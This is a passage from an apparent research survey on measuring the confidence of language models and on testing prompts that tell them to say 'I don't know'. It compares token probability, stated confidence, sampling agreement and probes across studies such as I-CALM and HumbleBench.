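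*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared five kinds of method on eight open models and found probes the most reliable. The paper scored each method by how well it ranked true statements above false ones, and questions the model would answer correctly above those it would not. The probes had the advantage of being trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset. In the question-answering test, every method had to work from the question alone, so "sequence probability" was the probability of the question's tokens, not the answer's. Its poor result there is therefore weak evidence about token probability as other studies use it.

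These studies rarely compared the same things, which may explain why their conclusions seem contradictory. Tian and colleagues tested stated confidence against repeated answers, Ni and colleagues tested a two-way label against a tuned cut-off, and Mahaut and colleagues tested a trained classifier against methods that required no training.

### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang removed many of these differences by holding the answers fixed. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 settings in total. In each setting, the model answered every question once and stated its confidence as a probability in the same reply. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text placed before the answer when they computed its token probability.

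The AUROC of token probability averaged 0.568 when measured after the bare question and 0.757 when measured after the full prompt that had produced the answers. It was higher after the full prompt in all 20 settings. The AUROC of stated confidence was 0.702 in both comparisons, because the stated confidences were the same. On average, then, stated confidence ranked the answers better than token probability measured after the bare question, but worse than token probability measured after the full prompt. In 8 of the 20 settings, the better measure changed from stated confidence to token probability by a margin that chance can't easily explain.

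The conclusion from ECE also switched in 8 settings, but for a different reason. The jump in average token probability described in the previous section moved that average from mostly below the models' accuracy to above it in every setting. Scores that are always low look best on hard questions, while scores that are always high look best on easy ones. Token probabilities were better calibrated after the full prompt in 8 of the 10 settings where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none of the settings where it got fewer than half right.

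Kim and Kang added the prompt piece by piece to find out which part mattered. In this version of the test, the answer always followed the word "Guess:".

| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.611 | 0.229 |
| A request for a short guess | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| The confidence prompt, without its request for a probability | 0.759 | 0.663 |
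| The full confidence prompt | 0.757 | 0.732 |

The largest gain came from the request for a short guess, which doesn't mention confidence. Asking for a probability raised the scores but left their ranking almost unchanged. The size of each effect depends on the rest of the prompt. When "Answer:" replaced "Guess:", asking for a probability lowered AUROC by 0.033.

A likely explanation is that a bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A chat model might begin with "The" or repeat part of the question, so a two-word answer gets a low probability even when the model is confident about the fact. Asking for a short answer removes this source of variation, so the probability better reflects the model's confidence in the fact. Kim and Kang's multiple-choice test fits this explanation. The model had to reply with a single letter even under the plainest prompt, and changing the prompt shifted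 the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average.

In a test of an instruction to admit ignorance, the baseline prompt should ask for the same form of answer as the instructed prompt. Otherwise, a weak baseline can make the instruction look more effective than it is. Suppose token probabilities after a bare question give an AUROC of 0.57, and stated confidence with the instruction gives 0.70. A request for a short answer, with no mention of doubt, might have raised the baseline to 0.72. The instruction would then have revealed nothing that the token probabilities didn't already contain.

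Token probability ranked the answers better than stated confidence on average when it was measured after the prompt that produced them. Kim and Kang repeated the test with answers the models gave when asked only for a short guess, and got an AUROC of 0.775 for token probability and 0.708 for stated confidence. The effect of changing the prompt also appeared in models with up to 72 billion parameters. However, all of these tests used short factual answers with no reasoning beforehand. Neither measure was close to calibrated in the main test, where the average ECE after the full prompt was 0.308 for token probability and 0.433 for stated confidence.

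### Low calibration error with little discrimination

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, sampling agreement and a probe in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The questions covered factual recall and mathematics. All three measures were available for 842 test questions, of which the models got 28% right. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, shows what a model would score by stating 28% confidence every time.

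| Reading | ECE | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| 28% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three readings but the worst Brier score. Its resolution, which measures how well a reading separates right answers from wrong ones, was only half that of sampling agreement, and its small advantage in calibration didn't make up for that. Choosing a reading by ECE alone would therefore mean choosing the least informative one.

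The low ECE also depended on rescaling. Before calculating it, Ghosh and colleagues used questions with known answers to rescale every reading, separately for each combination of model and question set. For stated confidence, they had asked the models to choose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". After rescaling, this confidence never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations. When the models instead gave a number from 0 to 100, about 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher. Without rescaling, such numbers would have been badly overconfident, because the models were usually wrong.

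Even a resolution of 0.032 is probably an overestimate, because the rescaling gives each combination of model and question set its own level. Pooling easy and hard sets then adds discrimination between sets, as in the example at the end of the previous section. Ghosh and colleagues report a related rise in the correlation between readings, to 0.83 after rescaling, which they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations. These differences probably also account for some of the resolution in the table for all three readings.

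Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on how they asked for it. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, chose one of the five labels, and decided whether to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero. If all three measured the same confidence, they should rank the questions in much the same order. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60. The number and the label correlated at 0.13, the label and the decision at 0.25, and the number and the decision at −0.07.

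The correlations are low partly because nearly all the stated percentages are 90 or above, which leaves little variation to correlate. But the models' choices also conflict with the percentages they stated. Under that scoring rule, a model with probability *p* of being right expects *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated 90% or more. For these small models, at least, instructions to state a percentage and to pass when unsure seem to draw on different information.

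### Probes in forecasting and arithmetic

Ghosh and colleagues found that the probe discriminated better than stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found a case where the two discriminated equally well and differed only in level. They studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model developed from Qwen3-8B to predict news events. For each question, the model read news articles, reasoned, and gave an answer with a probability. The probe used activations from late in the reasoning.

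Over 3,020 forecasts, the probe and stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe had a lower calibration error (ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093). Stated confidence was about right below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe recovers well-calibrated confidence that the model distorts when stating it. They may be right, but since the AUROCs are equal, the probe's better calibration could also come from the labelled forecasts that only it was trained on. A lookup table that turned 93 into 70 and 75 into 44 might have closed most of the calibration gap without any access to activations. In a separate test on maths problems, they did rescale the stated confidence of a model that had been through calibration training.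 The rescaled confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better than any other measure they tried.

Other results from the same study are more favourable to probes. On two general-purpose GLM models, the probe also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did. For GLM-4.5-Air, AUROC was 0.783 for the probe and 0.691 for stated confidence, and an advantage remained after excluding cases in which the model's reasoning had already revealed its probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the ranking advantage was no longer clear after a similar check. On news questions from a different source, the AUROC of GLM-4.5-Air's stated confidence fell to 0.587. The probe's ECE rose to 0.140 on these questions but was still lower than the 0.178 for stated confidence.

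In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) report a much wider difference between activations and text. They gave small Llama and Qwen models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. A probe distinguished contexts with a planted error from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model. It still reached at least 0.91 on types of error missing from its training data, so it was not just detecting the form of particular mistakes it had been trained on.

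Almost none of this appeared in the text. In ordinary mode, the models did not hedge in any of the 258 solutions examined for each. When asked for a confidence score, they used only the two ends of the scale, and the error rate was about the same at both.

The probe detected errors in the context rather than in the answer, so its results don't show that the models detected their own wrong answers and failed to report them. When Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict whether a planted error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than chance, so it would not have helped anyone decide which answers to check.

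This doesn't rule out a useful probe for wrong answers. They fitted this one to detect planted errors, and one fitted directly to failures might have done better. The failures were also probably few, since the models solved less than a third of the problems even without a planted error, and planting one lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points. The result does show that a probe can be nearly perfect at one task and useless for another that sounds almost the same.

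### What a probe measures

Researchers fit a probe for correctness to whether answers are right, but a model can firmly believe a wrong answer. It is therefore doubtful that the probe shows what the model believes, or that stated confidence is a distorted report of that belief. Model C in the first section, for example, stated 100% confidence in thirty wrong answers that it repeated every time. A successful probe would assign those answers a low probability, which would be valuable for catching the errors but would poorly describe a model whose behaviour shows no doubt.

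A probe may also be responding mainly to the question. Obscure subjects are harder than famous ones for almost any model, and activations contain plenty of information about the subject. Ghosh and colleagues compared their probes, which predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, with a simple text classifier based only on the question's words. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe did no better than the classifier at the earliest layer where it became informative. The probe outperformed the classifier in all 11 tests at its best layer, although choosing the best of 21 layers somewhat inflates its performance.

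Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made a similar comparison for correctness, with baselines that used features such as the question's words, length and topic. On Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved the accuracy of predicting whether an answer would be right by about 3 percentage points or less, within the noise. They were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, adding 7.4 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the activations added 21 to 25 points to the prediction of correctness on two standard sets of trivia questions, and most of the signal carried over between datasets. Kazei mentions that the developers of Llama 3 trained it to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and reports no similar training for the other models. So the information a probe can find differs greatly between models, and may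 partly depend on how they were trained.

A probe's success can also have other simple explanations. In the forecasting study, Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles in its prompt contained the answer, and only about 30% of the time when they didn't. A probe could separate right answers from wrong ones well just by detecting whether the articles contained the answer. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, which would be consistent with this. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a simple rule based on length beat two kinds of probe in all 20 runs of one comparison.

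Researchers can rule out differences between questions as an explanation by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with activations from early in a model's reasoning. Across questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about the particular answer, though less than one would infer from a high AUROC across mixed questions.

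When a probe finds real information about correctness in a model's activations, that information may also be visible in the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, while a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. But the difference between the model's own output scores for "YES" and "NO" already gave an AUROC of 0.89. The model's preference for "YES" tended to be stronger when the conclusion was valid, but it scored "YES" above "NO" in every case.

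Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly by shifting the scores relative to the cut-off while leaving their order largely intact. Some of what looks like hidden knowledge is therefore a badly placed cut-off, which a prompt can change. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank to 0.008. When the models wrote answers freely instead of choosing between two words, a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer matched or outperformed probes.

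Detecting information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the step with the planted error, the probe flagged 32% to 39% of cases, down from nearly all, but the final answers didn't become correspondingly more accurate. They describe their result as evidence of "decodability, not causation". An outside classifier could extract the information, but the model may not have used it to produce its answer.

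Finally, a probe's output depends on its training questions. When Mahaut and colleagues trained probes on statements from one dataset and tested them on another, the probes' scores fell by 0.15 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the probes still provided useful information. An instruction to admit ignorance may cause a similar problem, because it changes the prompt and therefore the activations. If a tester trains a probe without the instruction and then applies it to the instructed run, a change in the probe's output may not reflect a change in the model's confidence. Training and testing a separate probe under each prompt would be safer.

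### Which reading to use

The table summarises what each reading is useful for when testing an instruction.

| Reading | What it needs | Good for | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | Measuring what the user sees, and whether the instruction changed it | Bunches at high, round numbers; changes with the way of asking |
| Token probability | Access to the model's probabilities | Ranking short answers, after the prompt that produced them | Depends on the wording and on the text before the answer; poorly calibrated over long reasoning |
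| Sampling agreement | Several runs per question and a rule for matching answers | Finding unstable answers without access to the model's internals | Misses errors that the model repeats every time; costs about ten times as much with ten runs |
| Probe | Model weights and many questions with known answers | Flagging likely errors by one model on a familiar kind of question | May respond to the question rather than the answer; can get much worse on new questions |

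Most people testing an instruction on a commercial chatbot can measure only stated confidence and sampling agreement. To judge whether the instruction improved discrimination, they have to use sampling agreement from the run without the instruction as the baseline.

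## Telling a model to say "I don't know"

Telling a model to say "I don't know" is useful only if it declines questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. To check this, a tester has to get the model's answers to the questions it declined and count how many are wrong.

### Error capture, retention and J

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measure this with two rates. Error capture is the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withholds. Retention is the share of would-be right answers that it still gives. They combine the two as

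J = error capture + retention − 1

In signal detection terms, error capture is the hit rate H and retention is one minus the false-alarm rate F, so J equals H − F. J is 1 when a model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones, and 0 when it withholds right and wrong answers at the same rate, as it does if it answers everything or declines everything.

In the worked example from the section on testing, the instruction raises J from 0.13 (6/40 − 1/60) to 0.37 (20/40 − 8/60).

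J compares shares of answers rather than numbers, so it can make a very cautious model look good. Suppose a model would be right on 90 of 100 questions. If it withholds 5 of its 10 wrong answers and 27 of its 90 right ones, J is 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2, even though few people would give up 27 right answers to avoid 5 wrong ones.

### The plain instruction

Zong and colleagues tested a plain instruction on the 14,267 questions of PopQA. They told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, and then to add its best guess in the same reply. The table compares this with giving no instruction, with withholding the answers that had the lowest stated confidence, and with I-CALM, a longer prompt described in the next part. "Wrong" is the share of the answers given that were wrong.

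| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong | Error capture | Retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.044 |
| | Plain instruction | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| | Stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No instruction | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
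| | Plain instruction | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.306 |
| | Stated confidence | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.328 |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | No instruction | 96.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 0.048 |
| | Plain instruction | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| | Stated confidence | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.275 |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 |

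For GPT-5 mini, the plain instruction raised J from 0.044 to 0.345. Most of this rise came from the model declining more often, so it is not good evidence of a large improvement in judgement. Without the instruction, the model declined only 3% of the questions, so J could not have exceeded about 0.06 even if every refusal had replaced a wrong answer.

The instruction also made GPT-5 mini withhold 53% of the answers it would have got right. This over-abstention was almost total in Llama, which answered about 30 of the 14,267 questions, although roughly three in ten of its best guesses were right. Its J is therefore close to zero.

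The same words therefore left coverage at 70% in one model, 29% in another and almost nothing in a third. "If you truly don't know" sets no threshold, so each model applies its own. How readily a model follows instructions also matters. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told three older OpenAI models to abstain when evidence was insufficient, then asked them 100 questions with no supporting text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained on all 100, and GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62. When given a text that contained the answer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of ten questions, but that sample is too small to show much.

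The format of Zong and colleagues' test may have encouraged refusals, because a model had to add a best guess anyway and so lost nothing by saying "I don't know" first. With an ordinary chatbot prompt, the reply ends at the refusal, and coverage could be higher. The researchers also ran GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, but their appendix lists it under the identifier of a different model, GPT-5.5, so there is some doubt about which model produced its results.

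### Adding payoffs, a confidence request and norms

I-CALM adds three things to the permission to say "I don't know". It tells the model that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. It also opens with five general norms: be truthful, humble, careful about assumptions, responsible for your words and clear.

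The full prompt prevented the collapse in coverage. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions instead of 29%, and Llama 45% instead of almost none. Zong and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the GPT-5 mini prompt.

| Prompt | Coverage | Wrong | J | ECE, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Without the confidence request | 25% | 26% | 0.30 | none |
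| Without norms | 68% | 42% | 0.38 | 0.12 |

Payoffs and norms each made the model decline more often. The confidence request had the opposite effect and more than doubled coverage, possibly because the model could express doubt with a number instead of having to choose between a bare assertion and a refusal. The plain instruction, which also lacked a confidence request, had similarly low coverage.

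The norms had a stronger effect in the other two models, Gemini and Llama, where adding them raised J more than announcing payoffs did. Zong and colleagues tested five models on three sets of questions, and J was highest with the full prompt in 14 of the 15 combinations. They compared it with a version without norms and a version with neither norms nor a reward for abstaining. Since each addition usually also increases refusals, the higher J values don't by themselves show better judgement.

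Individual norms also made the model less accurate. With no norms, GPT-5 mini was wrong on 55.5% of the questions, counting both its answers and its best guesses. With only the norm against making assumptions without evidence, it was wrong on 61.4%. Google warns of a similar risk from blunt instructions such as "do not infer". With all five norms together, the figure fell back to 55.0%, though it's unclear from the experiment why.

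A model could reach a high J just by declining questions about obscure subjects. Zong and colleagues therefore ranked PopQA subjects by monthly Wikipedia page views and checked the most and least popular thirds separately. Under I-CALM, GPT-4o mini withheld 58% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its right ones on the popular third. On the obscure third, it withheld 72% of its wrong answers and kept 85% of its right ones. Its refusals separated right answers from wrong ones within each group, so the subjects' popularity can't fully explain the result. The model still withheld about one in five of its right answers about well-known subjects, a milder form of the Einstein problem from the first section.

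I-CALM also improved the calibration of stated confidence. The baseline prompt asked for confidence and allowed "I don't know" but had no payoffs or norms. With I-CALM, ECE over all questions fell from 0.172 to 0.104 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.389 to 0.332 for Gemini and from 0.533 to 0.446 for Llama. Gemini and Llama were still very poorly calibrated. In the ablation, most of the improvement for GPT-5 mini came from the payoffs. A lower ECE is not evidence of better discrimination between right and wrong answers.

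### What changes at equal coverage

A fair test of I-CALM holds coverage constant, so Zong and colleagues took the run with the simpler confidence prompt and kept only its most confident answers, as many as I-CALM gave. The "stated confidence" rows in the first table show the results.

For GPT-5 mini, this simple filter did slightly better than I-CALM. 32.3% of the answers it kept were wrong, compared with 35.5% for I-CALM. For Llama, I-CALM did clearly better, with 51.5% wrong compared with 57.1% for the filter. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement in J of 28.7% across the three models. That average combines a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini with rises of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

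Users would barely notice the gain for Gemini. Its J was 0.380 with I-CALM and 0.328 with the filter, but almost the same share of the answers it gave were wrong (32.2% and 33.0%), at the same coverage. The difference in J comes mainly from the withheld answers, of which the reported rates imply that 22% would have been right under I-CALM and 28% under the filter. Gemini's answers and best guesses together were also less accurate under I-CALM, at about 54% right instead of 56%. The refusals may have been better chosen under I-CALM, which made up for a less accurate run. Or saying "I don't know" first may have made Gemini's best guesses worse, which would inflate error capture without helping users. Asking for the best guess in a separate conversation, as Moon did, would help to distinguish these explanations.

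Telling Gemini to decline when it didn't know worked about as well as asking how sure it was and discarding the least confident 30% of its answers. The two methods happened to keep the same share of answers, so their error rates can be compared directly. The instruction left 32.5% of the given answers wrong and the filter 33.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

For GPT-5 mini, the plain instruction had much lower coverage than the filter, so their J values aren't directly comparable. If the bell-curve model of signal detection holds, filtering down to 29% of the answers would give a J of about 0.42, compared with 0.345 for the instruction. This suggests that the plain refusals lost some of the information in the model's stated confidence.

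These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, the prompt used for the filter also allowed the model to say "I don't know", so the baseline included the instruction being tested. Second, for Llama, Zong and colleagues also tried a filter based on token probability, which did worse than the one based on stated confidence, with a J of 0.148. But they measured token probability in the run with the plain instruction, where nearly every answer was a best guess after a refusal. Token probability depends strongly on the preceding text, so this result is weak evidence of how well the filter would work under a normal prompt.

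### Why J can rise when only the threshold moves

J depends on both discrimination and the threshold. In the bell-curve model, the relation is

J = Φ(d′/2 − c) − Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ reverses the function z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a rate. For a fixed d′, J is largest when c is 0 and falls towards zero in both directions. A model that rarely declines has a high c and therefore a low J, however good its discrimination. Making it more cautious brings c closer to 0 and raises J.

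This is why J rose so much in the worked example even though d′ stayed at about 1.1. At that d′, moving the threshold alone can raise J to 0.42.

GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the error capture and retention that Zong and colleagues report. In all but the last prompt, the model was also asked to state its confidence.

| Prompt for GPT-5 mini | Coverage | J | d′ | c |
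|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs for right and wrong answers only | 85% | 0.212 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Same, plus 0.4 points for "I don't know" | 69% | 0.381 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Same, plus norms (full I-CALM) | 56% | 0.444 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| Plain instruction, no payoffs or norms | 29% | 0.345 | 1.08 | −0.62 |

From the first row to the third, J more than doubles while d′ rises by only 0.1. Moving the threshold while d′ stayed at 1.12 would have raised J to about 0.41. The plain instruction moved the threshold past the point where J is highest, so the model refused more often and J was lower.

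The third row differs from the second only in adding the norms, and its d′ is no higher. With other payoffs, the result varied. At a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, adding the norms raised d′ from 1.27 to 1.53. When Zong and colleagues multiplied all three original payoffs by 10, which leaves the best strategy unchanged, the norms lowered d′ from 1.48 to 1.23 and J from 0.468 to 0.451. At 1,000 times the original payoffs, they lowered J from 0.463 to 0.427. The norms consistently made GPT-5 mini decline more often, but whether they improved or worsened its discrimination depended on details that shouldn't matter.

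The Llama result is the best evidence that a longer prompt can do more than move the threshold. Coverage was equal, so a change of threshold can't explain why fewer of Llama's answers were wrong. But the comparison shows only that I-CALM's refusals were better than Llama's stated confidence, which was already a poor guide.

### A cautious prompt for questions about images

The largest experiment on this question used images. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduced HumbleBench, a set of 22,831 multiple-choice questions about photographs. Each question offers four specific answers and "None of the above", which is correct for 14.6% of the questions. The researchers tested 20 open models with and without a prompt telling them to be highly cautious and to choose "None of the above" unless the image clearly supported another option.

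| Average over 20 models | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chose "None of the above" | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Hits (chose it when correct) | 25.7% | 37.4% |
| False alarms (chose it when incorrect) | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| Right when a specific answer was correct | 71.3% | 64.6% |
| d′ | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| c | 1.27 | 0.86 |

The models chose "None of the above" nearly twice as often. They chose it more often both when it was correct and when one of the other options was. The threshold for rejecting the options fell in 18 of the 20 models, and the models' average ability to tell correct options from incorrect ones fell slightly.

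The study's main summary measure, the "humility score", nevertheless improved from 60.3% to 63.1%. The score is the average of the hit rate and the share of valid questions on which the model avoided a false alarm. It equals (J + 1)/2, so J rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Anyone reading only that score would conclude that the cautious prompt had made the models better at recognising bad options.

Calculating d′ from the average hit and false-alarm rates gives 0.97 before and 0.90 after, while averaging the models' separate d′ values gives 1.15 and 1.02. Both methods show a fall, but their results differ because z is a nonlinear function of the rate and the models had very different thresholds. Under the ordinary prompt, Molmo-D had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and Cambrian had one of 28.6%. Their z-values are −2.57 and −0.56, which average −1.57. The average of the two rates is 14.6%, which has a z-value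 of −1.05. Averaging the rates first therefore gives a higher z-value for false alarms. It changes the z-value for hits less, so d′ comes out too low. The average of the separate d′ values is the better summary because each one describes a real model.

The size of the fall shouldn't be taken too literally. DeepSeek-VL2 and Molmo-D account for about half of it, and their accuracy on questions with a valid specific answer also dropped from above 70% to below 40% under the cautious prompt. The median model lost about 0.1 in d′, and the change of threshold alone could have caused a loss that small if the bell curves have unequal spreads. Ovis-2 improved most clearly, from 0.70 to 1.21. It tended to pick the last option regardless of what the option said, and "None of the above" always came last, so the longer prompt may have weakened this habit rather than improved the model's judgement.

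In another test, the researchers replaced every photograph with random noise, so that "None of the above" was the only defensible answer. The models chose it for 54% of the questions. An instruction to rely strictly on visual evidence raised this to 66%, but the effect varied widely. InternVL3 went from 38% to 89%, while DeepSeek-VL2 fell from 71% to 6%. Five people who answered ordinary HumbleBench questions chose "None of the above" on 67.5% of the questions where it was correct. None of the models did better than 52.5% on the same questions, so their low scores can't be due only to impossible questions.

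This is weaker evidence about factual recall than its size suggests. A model can reject four descriptions of a photograph by checking each one against evidence in the prompt, and "None of the above" is an answer that can be right or wrong. A model that declines to give a composer's birthday can check only against what it learned in training, and it is declining even though a correct date exists. The test also left out the strongest models. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and the other large models in the study answered only under the ordinary prompt.

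### Stating the threshold

A prompt can state a confidence threshold instead of leaving it to the model. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks do this in every question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

The penalty makes the instruction and the score agree. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

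p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, a target of 75% a penalty of 3, and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, but that would make answering worthwhile at anything above 67%.)

Kalai and colleagues compare this to school exams that deduct marks for wrong answers and announce the deduction in advance. If a benchmark penalises errors without stating by how much, a model that rarely abstains can score best under one penalty and a model that often abstains can score best under another. If the prompt states the confidence target, a single model can adapt to it and score best under every penalty. They use the term "behavioral calibration" for the ideal behaviour, in which the model answers when its chance of being right is above the target, whatever the target is, and otherwise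 says "I don't know". A tester can check for this by varying the target and measuring accuracy and errors, without asking the model for a percentage.

Kalai and colleagues offered this as a proposal and left open whether existing models behave this way. I-CALM's payoffs provide a partial test, because they imply a target too. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and a reward of *g* for "I don't know", answering is worthwhile when

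p > (1 + g)/2

A reward of 0.4 therefore sets a target of 70%. Zong and colleagues varied only the reward in the prompt. If GPT-5 mini had followed the payoffs, it should have become more selective as the target rose.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied target | Coverage | Right among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 56.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
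| 0.8 | 90% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Coverage hardly changed, and the answers were no more accurate at a target of 90% than at 60%. GPT-4o mini's coverage changed just as little, staying between 53% and 55%. Overconfidence could be part of the explanation for that model, since a model can answer only when its stated confidence meets the target and still be wrong far more often than the target allows. GPT-4o mini gave most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more and most of its withheld guesses about 0.3 or 0.5, so few fell between the lowest and highest targets.

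The results with more extreme payoffs are harder to explain that way. With a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure. It still answered 69% of the questions, and 42.5% of those answers were wrong, about the same as with a penalty of 1 point. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, the best strategy was never to answer. The model said "I don't know" to more of the questions it would have got wrong (78%), but it still answered 68% of those it would have got right.

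Mentioning a reward for abstaining changed GPT-5 mini's behaviour, but the size of the reward mattered little within the ordinary range. The payoffs seem to have worked more as a hint that abstaining was welcome than as numbers for the model to calculate with. Under the main I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini scored 4,823 points on PopQA, fewer than the 5,707 it would have scored by saying "I don't know" to all 14,267 questions.

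On harder questions, the gap was wider still. SimpleQA-Verified is a set of obscure factual questions on which GPT-5 mini was wrong 87% of the time without any instruction. Under I-CALM, with an implied target of 70%, it still answered 74% of them, and 87% of those answers were wrong. Moon's small open models, as described earlier, made the opposite mistake and declined nearly everything. A number in the prompt is therefore no guarantee of a matching threshold in either direction. (Training models on such targets is a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

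### Telling a model that an error is risky

Models do move their thresholds a long way in response to some descriptions of risk. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 the three two-way tasks described earlier, such as telling spoken from written sentences. The prompt described the first answer as high-risk in one condition and the second answer as high-risk in another. In a third condition, it mentioned no risk. They used about 10,000 sentences or more for each estimate.

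In this set-up, a lower c means the model gives the second answer more readily. On the spoken-or-written task, GPT-5's c was −0.13 with no mention of risk, −1.21 when the first answer was risky and 1.00 when the second was. GPT-5 therefore avoided the risky answer in both cases, as it did on all three tasks. For DeepSeek and Mistral, c usually shifted in the same direction but by less. DeepSeek's corresponding values were 0.05, −0.43 and 0.23. Mistral's c hardly changed when the second answer was risky, going from 0.17 to 0.15.

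Discrimination (d′) stayed about the same in most comparisons between risk conditions. It differed clearly in 4 of 27, all in GPT-5 or DeepSeek, so the threshold wasn't always the only thing that changed. The largest difference was 41%, in GPT-5's detection of missing words.

Avoiding one kind of error makes the other more common. GPT-5's d′ on the spoken-or-written task was about 2.3. At that level, moving c from −0.13 to −1.21 means the model wrongly gives the safe answer to about half of the sentences for which the risky answer is correct, up from about 15%. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad the risky error is. Because the prompt described the risk in words rather than numbers, the experiment shows that the threshold moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved by the right amount.

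The models also had to choose one of the two answers, so they couldn't say "I don't know". The result supports the idea that a prompt can change how much evidence a model requires before it gives a particular answer, but it doesn't show that the model would decline a factual question for the same reason. Adding an option to abstain can itself change a model's behaviour, as the section on internal changes explains.

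### Telling a model what to look for

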